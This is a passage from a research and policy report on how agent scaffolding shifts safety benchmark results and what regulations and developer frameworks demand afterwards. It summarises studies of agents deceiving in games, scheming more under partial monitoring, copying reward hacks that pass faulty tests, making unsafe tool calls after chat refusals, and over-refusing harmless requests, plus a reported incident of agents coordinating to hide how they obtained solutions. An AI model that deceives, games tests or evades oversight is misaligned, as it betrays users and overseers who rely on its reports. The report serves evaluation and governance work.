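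Even a benchmark score for one model can combine opposite changes. Map-reduce cut GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless requests from 57.1% to 37.1%, which is an improvement, but it also cut Llama 4's refusals of unsafe requests from 94.4% to 83.2%, which is a decline in safety. The refusal benchmark as a whole improved by 8.4 points. On the control questions about AI, map-reduce changed whether the answer was right in 30.9% of cases but moved the average by less than one point.

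### How map-reduce changed the question

Suppose a BBQ passage mentions a 22-year-old and a 78-year-old waiting in a bank, and the question is which of them had forgotten a password. The options are the younger person, the older person and "cannot be determined", which is correct. Under map-reduce, one worker might get the sub-question "Who is more likely to forget a password?" without the option to answer "cannot be determined". The final call includes the original options, but it also includes the worker's confident answer.

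Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the workers. DeepSeek's rate of biased answers to open BBQ questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce.

Gringras then gave the options back to the workers and ran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions again with five models. The share of the loss that this recovered is

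recovery = (options restored − map-reduce) ÷ (direct − map-reduce)

Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 under map-reduce. Restoring the options brought the count to 186, recovering 29 of the 32 lost safe answers (91%).

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
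| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Most of Opus's loss on these two benchmarks looks like an artefact, but most or all of the loss for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 has some other cause. This division is approximate because Gringras also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction alone may have helped.

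Two smaller comparisons support the same explanation. Asking models to reason at length, without splitting the question, changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points on a set of 200 questions, so longer reasoning does not explain the losses. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, has a map-reduce chain in which workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 4 points with LangChain's chain and 28 points with Gringras's version. An evaluator who records only "map-reduce" would treat these two as the same scaffolding.

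The artefact on BBQ is a useful sign that the workers are missing information. Few users supply a list of lettered answers, so this loss might never occur in deployment, but a product that splits up its work could drop something else that matters, such as a user's warning about an allergy.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended answers

The missing options led Gringras to test how much the answer format matters by itself. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once with options and once in their own words.

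| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference, pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Measured safety rose by about 5 to 20 points when questions were open-ended instead of multiple-choice. The format can also change which model scores best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often on multiple-choice questions, at 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus. On open-ended questions, Opus led with 75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

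The scoring changed along with the format, so this experiment cannot separate a change in what the models wrote from a change in how it was scored. Software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones and may have been lenient. A generally lenient judge should also have raised the control scores, but those did not rise. However, each benchmark had its own judging instructions, so the judge could still have been lenient on one and strict on another.

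The study's own revision shows how easily such comparisons can change. Gringras first reported a BBQ gap of 16.2 points in the post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The revision put the gap at 4.8 points because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% while the open-ended score stayed the same. That change is larger than most of the scaffolding effects in the study.

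Other scoring choices had effects of similar size. Gringras read the raw responses and found that a fault in the answer-extraction software had produced a false gap of 48 points. Detecting refusals by keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Under map-reduce, the scoring software could not read 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers. Opus's score on those benchmarks fell by 14.7 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe and by 10.7 points if Gringras left them out.

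### The wording of a review step

One of Gringras's experiments comes close to isolating a change in behaviour. All six models answered 300 BBQ questions and 300 TruthfulQA questions through chains of four calls. The chains differed only in how forcefully the model was told to look for bias or misconceptions.

When the instructions for the review were minimal, BBQ scores stayed within 4 points of the scores without a review. The most forceful instructions to look for bias lowered every model's score, by amounts ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the loss came from questions that the passage had answered. Across the six models, the share of "unknown" answers to those questions rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Forceful instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by 0.4 points for Opus and 18.7 for Llama 4.

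All the chains used the same questions and the same number of calls, so the wording must have changed the answers. In this test, adding "check this for bias" made some models much worse at reading a passage, though a developer might regard the addition as harmless. These results are descriptive because Gringras did not run the planned statistical tests.

### How far the benchmark results reach

All four benchmarks measure everyday forms of safety, and none tests whether a model would help with a weapon, deceive its developers or sabotage a task. The scaffoldings were also simple. The tool loop had no access to the web or outside files, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the safety of an agent with a browser from the finding that the tool loop made little difference.

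Gringras worked alone and built the software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. When Opus's results are excluded, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small effects of the tool loop and the critic pair are no longer statistically significant. The best check would be for another team to repeat the study using software built with a different model.

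As with capability, scaffolding explains little of the variation in individual answers (0.5%, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark). Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single overall safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to justify basing a release decision on one combined score.

### Refusals when the model has tools

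A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still carry it out when it has tools. Kumar and colleagues, as summarised in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), found that attacks on the older model GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat and 74% of the time when it controlled a browser. Every model tested in *Mind the GAP* (2026) showed some gap between what it refused in text and what it did with tools.

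In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) studied the move from chat to tool use in steps. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests and changed only the surrounding instructions and tools. First they added a system prompt that described the model as an agent. Then they showed the model the relevant tools but asked for an answer in words. Finally, they told the model to carry out the request.

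| Refusal rate | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, answer in words | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 99% | 74% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 81% | 54% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 85% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 92% | 79% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 83% | 79% |

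Describing the model as an agent usually had little effect on refusal rates. Adding tools lowered them, and telling the model to act lowered them further. Refusal rates in chat predicted the size of the drop poorly. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but when told to act, Qwen3-32B refused 30% of the time and Gemma-4-12B refused 78% of the time.

Part of the drop in measured safety may be an artefact of the tests. A language model judged the answers in the conditions without tools, while software checked for harmful tool calls in the conditions with tools. This change in scoring coincides with the drop when tools are first added, but not with the further drop of 3 to 44 points when the model is told to act. Not all of that further drop reflects weaker caution, because a model asked to answer in words has less reason to call a tool.

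Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, concentrated on requests that a model had already refused. They wrote matched prompts for finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave five open-weight models tools such as one for making wire transfers and one for changing a student's grade. Fixed rules identified unsafe calls, for example a call that asked for protected patient data or claimed to skip an approval. If *R* is the set of harmful requests that the model refused in chat, the researchers' measure is

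divergence = (requests in *R* that led to an unsafe tool call) ÷ (all requests in *R*)

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%. Command R 7B had the lowest divergence, at 10%, but this may reflect how rarely it used tools rather than caution. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. If later scaffolding led it to use tools more often, its rate of unsafe actions could rise sharply.

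Gupta and colleagues also named the tools to use in the tool version of each request, so their headline figure combines the effect of having tools with the effect of different wording. Their comparison of system prompts is cleaner because the tools and scoring rules stayed the same.

| Divergence | Neutral system prompt | With safety reminders | Encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
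| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Safety reminders helped every model, though Mistral-7B barely improved. A developer who removes such a reminder to save tokens could lose much of the safety measured in an earlier test. Encouraging tool use roughly doubled the rate for Mistral-7B and Command R but lowered it for the other three, so its effect would have been hard to predict.

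The two experiments cover open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Rodríguez and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of their runs, so the exact rates may not apply to the leading commercial models. Evaluations of those models still need to count actions, because a test that checks only the model's text cannot detect an unsafe tool call.

### Prompts that change how often models deceive

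A sentence in a prompt can also change how honest a model is. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had eight frontier models play a game in groups of four. Three rooms held food, which was worth more to an agent that did not have to share it, and agents lost a point for entering a "death room". The researchers told one agent which room was dangerous and counted it as deceptive if it lured others there, lied, bluffed or kept the information to itself. No prompt told it to deceive anyone, but it did so in 73% of 392 runs.

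The researchers then told all four agents that one of them knew which room was dangerous, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5, but stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Outright falsehoods were the main form of deception in 42 runs, up from one, mostly because informed agents denied knowing anything when others asked.

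Warning the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal had much less effect. Only Claude Opus 5 changed substantially, from 100% to 76%. A reviewer reading the two sentences beforehand could easily have guessed that the one about death would matter more.

The same judges and rules classified every run, so these are changes in behaviour. It is less certain how well they apply outside the game, because the prompt asked agents to maximise their score and described the informed agent's knowledge as secret, and a model may deceive more readily in a game than at work. The definition is also broad and includes silence. Casey and colleagues suspect that the new sentence worked largely through the other agents, which began asking who was informed. If so, testing the informed agent alone would have missed most of the effect.

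*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied four features of 400 office and software scenarios: whether the agent had a long-term goal, such as preserving itself; how much pressure it was under; whether the prompt hinted at a strategy; and what the agent believed others could see. Adding a long-term goal increased scheming the most in all five agents. Several commercial models schemed more when told that someone was watching their actions but not their reasoning. A developer who adds a partial monitor and mentions it in the prompt might therefore get worse behaviour.

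Ruan and colleagues tested older models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when given a long-term goal and a hint. This selection raises the overall scheming rates and may exaggerate the effect of the goal.

Testing under calm conditions can underestimate how often a model deceives. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine frontier models on paired versions of professional tasks, one neutral and one with pressure, incentives or an opportunity to deceive. Some models that rarely deceived in the neutral version were susceptible to deceiving in the other. If a new system prompt introduces sales targets or deadlines, a low deception rate in the neutral version is weak evidence that the model will stay honest.

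### Cheating that spreads among agents

Orchestration lets agents see and imitate one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a model session that submitted work. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. The study counted an agent as cheating if its code passed the faulty test.

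When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to the team structure. The sentence explained that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Cheating occurred in 30 of 68 single agents given that sentence and in 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

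When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One accepted example raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The example could have acted as permission to cheat or shown agents how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the code the same and changed only its label. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission played a part. Most agents still copied the code, which suggests that having a working method also mattered. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated.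 Even if a reviewer in the orchestration rejects almost every cheat, other agents may still cheat if they can see the rejected work.

Cheating also persisted from one task to the next. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. How long a bad example influences agents therefore depends partly on what the scaffolding carries forward between tasks.

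To test how far cheating spreads from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours without labels. A single planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% if honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings worked far less well after the system had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

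Because the model, the task and the definition of cheating stayed the same, these comparisons are good evidence that behaviour changed. They are narrower evidence about which models are safe in teams, since about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The ranking of developers may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

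Agents have also influenced one another outside planned experiments. During the July 2026 break-ins by OpenAI models, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Some tested ways to hide how they had obtained their solutions, according to METR's investigation, which Casey and colleagues cite. An evaluation that runs one isolated agent at a time does not expose it to messages from other agents.

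## What laws and developers' policies require after a scaffolding change

No AI law specifies which tests to run after each kind of scaffolding change, whereas FDA's guidance does so for changes to tablets. The main laws in Europe, California and New York each set a general standard, such as a "material" or "substantial" change, and largely leave the developer to decide when a change meets it. Only the European rules name added tools as a possible reason for a new assessment.

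### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, because these models may create what it calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control over a model. A company can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement powers begin, including the power to recall a model.

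The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models and not to AI systems, but its glossary says that one model can have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". On that definition, a developer that gives an old model a browser has created a new version of it. The developer should also consider the other software that people can be expected to build the model into.

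Before releasing a model, the developer writes a report for the EU's AI Office that explains why the systemic risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". The measure gives five examples of such grounds, and a change of scaffolding could fall under any of them. The illustrations on the right are hypothetical.

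| Ground for an update | Scaffolding change that could meet it |
|---|---|
| One of the conditions that the developer described in its report has come about | The report assumed no internet access, and the product gains a browser |
| Capabilities, tendencies or affordances change materially, for example through further training, additional tools or more inference compute | The developer adds a terminal or raises the token budget tenfold |
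| The model's use or its integration into AI systems changes materially | A model that answered questions now manages a company's servers |
| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | An agent with a new tool nearly disables a hospital network |
| Outside developments undermine the earlier evaluations or improve evaluation methods | Researchers publish scaffolding that draws far more out of the model |

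Affordances are what a model's situation lets it do, including through access to tools and computing power. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while it works, and a larger token budget usually increases it. The measure does not name prompts, memory or orchestration, but they count if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do.

A developer that deliberately changes a model and puts the changed version on the market must finish the updated report and the full risk assessment behind it before release. If an incident or an outside discovery prompts the update, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the incident or discovery.

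The AI Office does not have to approve the update and may not see it until after the release. The developer must share the update within five business days of its own managers confirming it. It can delay by up to 15 business days if it sends the AI Office an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. In FDA's terms, the company must have its evidence ready before selling the changed product but only has to notify the regulator.

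A full assessment means identifying the risks, analysing each one, deciding whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adding safeguards and assessing again. The developer does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". How much it can reuse depends on how broad the original tests were. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to test the model with the scaffolding and tools of its planned products, and to elicit as much from it as relevant attackers could. The original tests may therefore already cover a tool that the developer planned from the start, but they probably won't cover one it thought of later.

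The Code also requires developers to run quicker tests, such as automated evaluations, at trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers choose these points and justify them in a safety framework. The points can depend on elapsed time, inference compute or affordances, so a developer could decide to run a short set of tests whenever it adds a tool. The results may then lead to a full assessment, and each company sets its own threshold between the two levels of testing.

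### The six-month rule

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has undermined the justification. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk identified.

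The first exception does not contain the word "materially", so even small changes to a model's affordances make it unavailable. Suppose a developer adds a calendar tool in January, a file search in March and a second sub-agent in May, and judges each change too small to justify an update. In July the developer must still carry out a full assessment of the model with all three additions. The rule therefore gives some protection against small changes adding up, a problem FDA handles by comparing each changed tablet with the original formula. But the rule covers only the developer's most capable models, and a risky combination could be in use for months before the review.

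### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2.2 lets a developer treat a model as similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. For such comparisons, the glossary defines a model as a single version, so the model with its old tools can serve as the reference for the same model with new ones. The comparison covers one systemic risk at a time, so an agent with a new terminal might qualify for manipulation but not for cyberattacks.

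The reference model must normally have passed the full assessment, with a report sent to the AI Office. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can qualify without the full assessment, but it can rarely serve as the reference for a leading model today, because the new model must not score higher than the reference.

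The new version then has to meet three conditions:

1. After working through the possible risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any "materially different" scenario for how the harm could happen. An agent that can now send emails might fail here, because it could deceive people directly instead of drafting messages for someone else.
2. The new version scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a "negligible" margin of error. The developer can disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
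3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The second condition is easy to check but may not be very informative about new scaffolding. A model can answer a set of science questions without opening its new browser, so its score may stay the same even if it has become better at finding and combining information. The condition also works only for capability, where a lower score suggests less danger. In Vaid's experiments, adding a single sentence made cheating far more common, and a benchmark of programming ability might well not have detected the change.

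For most scaffolding changes, the outcome will therefore depend on the third condition. A new tool is always a known difference in affordances, so the developer has to judge whether it could foreseeably increase the risk. The Eprex case suggests that a company can know exactly what it changed and still not foresee the harm.

The drug regulators' finding of comparability under ICH Q5E addresses a similar problem but requires more.

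| | Similarly safe or safer | Comparable under Q5E |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No material increase in risk | Highly similar, with no harm expected from any differences |
| If the new version is much safer | It qualifies | It may not be comparable |
| Tests | Lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art | Tests chosen to detect what the change might have done; routine batch tests are generally inadequate |
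| Pass mark | A "negligible" margin, with no duty to fix it beforehand | Criteria set in advance |
| Unresolved doubt | A "sufficiently wide safety margin" | More laboratory work, or studies in animals or people |

The Code's one-sided standard makes sense for dangerous capabilities, since a model doesn't need to stay equally good at designing weapons. The pass mark is a more serious weakness, because a developer that sees the results before deciding what counts as negligible can nearly always choose a margin that lets the model pass.

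When a model qualifies for a risk, the developer does not have to get an independent external evaluation of that risk or give outside researchers free access to study it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates, but the main duty in Measure 7.6 still applies. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of a company that shows its largest model is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one.

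### Triggers in California, New York and the AI Act

| Law | Trigger | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | A "substantial modification" of the system | Original start date of August 2026 for most duties; the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 |

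California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's main duties, requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or modified model. If the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Smaller developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and languages.

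SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but its other definitions suggest that the legislature was mainly thinking about training. In AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". New scaffolding needs no further training, so a developer could plausibly argue that it does not modify the model.

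California's law lets large developers decide when a model has been modified enough to require a new report. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it decides this. A scaffolding change alone therefore requires a new report if the company's framework treats it as a substantial modification. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but it does not have to review the term "substantial modification".

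New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same wording and also leaves the threshold to the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the legislature gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make rules, which could make the threshold clearer. The law also allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. These fines may encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since a promise to retest after every new tool is easier to break than a promise to retest when appropriate.

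Both states also require large developers to submit, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company that gives its own research agents new tools might report the effects in these summaries, but only if it has assessed them.

In the EU AI Act, the term "substantial modification" matters mainly for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The provider must then have the system assessed again. Because these rules apply to the whole system, a change of scaffolding alone can count as substantial. If a recruitment product gains a memory of past candidates, for example, its accuracy and fairness may change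 even though the model has not. The new assessment would cover matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight in recruitment, but not whether the model could now break into a network.

### What the developers' own frameworks cover

The US laws rely on developers' own policies, so the wording of those policies matters. Companies revise them often, and California requires a review at least once a year.

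The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came closest to making scaffolding a trigger for fresh work. It covered agentic systems that substantially extended what AI could do, and significant changes to how OpenAI deployed an existing model. A major new feature would require fresh work if it meant that the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied. This test rightly focuses on whether the old evidence still applies, but the word "reasonably" leaves much to OpenAI's judgement.

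Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 required a risk assessment before the first external release of a frontier model. Later versions of the model needed another assessment if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Adding a tool could lead to either change, though the framework did not list tools as a reason for a new assessment.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that accounts for better methods), or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The six-month limit could cover better scaffolding without anyone having to measure its effect. Anthropic then replaced this system with one built around risk reports every three to six months.

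| Developer | Trigger for new work | Where scaffolding comes in |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | A significant change that makes earlier reports inapplicable | New features and agentic systems can be triggers; evaluators use the best available scaffolding |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Evaluators add scaffolding to reflect the systems people are likely to build |
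| Anthropic (until early 2026) | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Gains from elicitation accumulate over time |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mention scaffolding mainly in their instructions for running capability tests. If evaluators used the strongest scaffolding available, a product with simpler scaffolding is unlikely to exceed the measured capability, and the result can remain valid until someone builds better scaffolding. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model's tendencies, because a model may cheat or deceive more often with weaker scaffolding.

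### Two cases

The launch of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 shows how much work a major change can involve. OpenAI repeated old tests and added new ones. As a precaution, it also treated the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It launched the product without memory, partly to limit what an attacker could extract through prompt injection.

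The testing of ChatGPT agent is a good example to follow when a product's tools change. It is weaker evidence of what a developer would do after changing only the scaffolding, because ChatGPT agent also used a newly trained model, which would have needed testing anyway.

In November 2025, METR used a shorter process to assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for long programming tasks. METR had already evaluated GPT-5 and judged it unlikely to pose catastrophic risks of the kinds it examined. For the newer model, METR repeated its measurement of the length of tasks the model could complete. The estimate was about 2 hours 40 minutes of human working time, compared with about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, with wide uncertainty around both. METR based its risk assessment of the newer model on the earlier evaluation, this modest increase and the absence of other changes critical to the risk.

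The argument has the same structure as a finding of comparability. It combines old evidence, a new test of the most likely difference, and reasons to believe that the rest has stayed much the same. Testing task length was sensible because OpenAI had trained the model to keep working after its context was compacted. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that little else changed, because an outside evaluator depends largely on the developer to disclose other changes. METR was also comparing two models, so the case is a precedent for the reasoning but not for any particular scaffolding change.

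### What the rules leave open

Two companies could add the same terminal to similar models and reach opposite conclusions about whether the change is material, because none of the laws sets a numerical threshold, such as a rise of so many points on a cyber test or a given increase in the token budget. There are good reasons to leave thresholds out of the law, since a new tool's effects vary greatly with the model and the task, and a fixed limit would go out of date quickly. These reasons don't justify letting developers leave thresholds out of their own frameworks, where they could base them on their own tests and revise them every year. The laws also don't provide for a regulator to approve specific changes in advance, as the FDA does for some AI medical devices, except that the AI Act exempts changes planned in a high-risk system's original assessment.

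These rules leave a larger gap for scaffolding built by other companies. California and New York both define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, so a company that builds a powerful agent around somebody else's model has no duty under either law to test the combination. The EU Code also covers few companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs say they assumed while drafting that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and scaffolding uses none.

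The Code gives the model's developer some responsibility for what others build. The developer must record how its model fits into AI systems, as far as it knows, and monitor the model after release. The Code suggests doing this monitoring by watching software repositories and public forums. If the developer learns from an outside company's scaffolding that the old evaluations greatly underestimated the model, it has grounds to update its report under Measure 7.6. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the signatories and the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests before release.

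Requirements that apply after a scaffolding change work only if the developer learns of the change. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see some of what customers do with it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model privately with new tools and a larger budget, and the developer may find out only after an incident.

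## Sorting scaffolding changes by the evidence they need

A developer that has reworded a prompt or added a tool must decide what to test before release. For changes to tablets, the FDA guides this decision by sorting the changes into levels, and the scheme below sorts scaffolding changes the same way. The scheme is this report's own proposal, and no regulator has adopted it.

For a "record only" change, the developer logs it, gives a reason for expecting no effect and runs no new tests. A targeted retest repeats the tests whose results are most likely to change. A full re-evaluation repeats every test that supports a claim and adds new ones for risks that the old tests did not cover.

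### Five questions that set the level

The developer starts by asking whether the change alters:

1. what the model sees, such as its instructions, its tool descriptions or the record of its earlier steps;
2. what it can do, for example by adding a tool or widening a permission;
3. how long or how often it can act;
4. whom it works with, including other instances of the same model;
5. what stands between it and the world, such as a filter, a sandbox or a person who approves its actions.

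The developer then sets a level for capability, safety and safeguard claims separately, because one change can affect them very differently.

| Situation | Level |
|---|---|
| All five answers are no | Record only |
| An answer is yes, but the old evaluation already covered the new condition | Record only |
| An answer is yes, and the developer can say which results might move and has tests that would detect it | Targeted retest |
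| The developer cannot say which results might move, has no test that would detect the effect, or has removed a protection that the claim relied on | Full re-evaluation |

The developer needs grounds for expecting a change to have no effect, as with ICH's established conditions. If a developer cannot tell which row applies, it should run a targeted retest, much as the EU puts unlisted variations in its middle category.

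Two further rules come from the FDA's levels for tablet changes. A change moves up one level if the old result was close to a danger threshold, as some tablet changes do if the drug has a narrow therapeutic range. The developer also compares each new version with the last one that had a full evaluation, so that small changes cannot gradually take the system far from the tested configuration.

### Eight common changes

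The table applies the questions to eight changes, assuming that the old evaluation did not cover the new condition. An asterisk marks an entry based on reasoning alone.

| Change | Questions answered yes | Capability | Safety | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded tool description | 1 | Targeted retest | Targeted retest* | Record only* |
| New system prompt | 1 | Targeted retest | Full re-evaluation | Targeted retest |
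| Added browsing | 1, 2, 5 | Targeted retest | Full re-evaluation | Full re-evaluation |
| Code runner with network access | 1, 2, 5 | Full re-evaluation* | Full re-evaluation | Full re-evaluation* |
| Context compaction | 1, 3 | Targeted retest | Targeted retest | Targeted retest |
| Tenfold token budget | 3 | Targeted retest | Targeted retest* | Targeted retest* |
| Split into sub-agents | 1, 4 | Targeted retest | Full re-evaluation | Targeted retest |
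| Removed output filter | 5 | Record only* | Targeted retest* | Full re-evaluation* |

### Changes to what the model reads

Rewording a tool's description can change how often the model uses it. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), researchers gave models two identical tools and added a sentence to one description, recommending that tool as the most effective and urging the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used that tool more than seven times as often as the other.

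Changing how tools are described can also change success rates. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) compares five ways of describing the same tools to GPT-4.1. On one group of multi-step tasks, the model completed 41% to 64% of the subtasks, depending on the descriptions. On one group of single-step tasks, the range was only 67% to 76%, so a retest should include tasks that take several steps.

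A full re-evaluation would be excessive when only the wording of tool descriptions changes, because new wording cannot give an agent a new function. *AT-AT* (2026) compares agents that had rebuilt tools with agents that had only new tool descriptions. In one phone-company task, an agent with a new lookup tool found the customer's line directly from the phone number. An agent with only new descriptions also finished the task, but it had to ask the user and check the lines one at a time.

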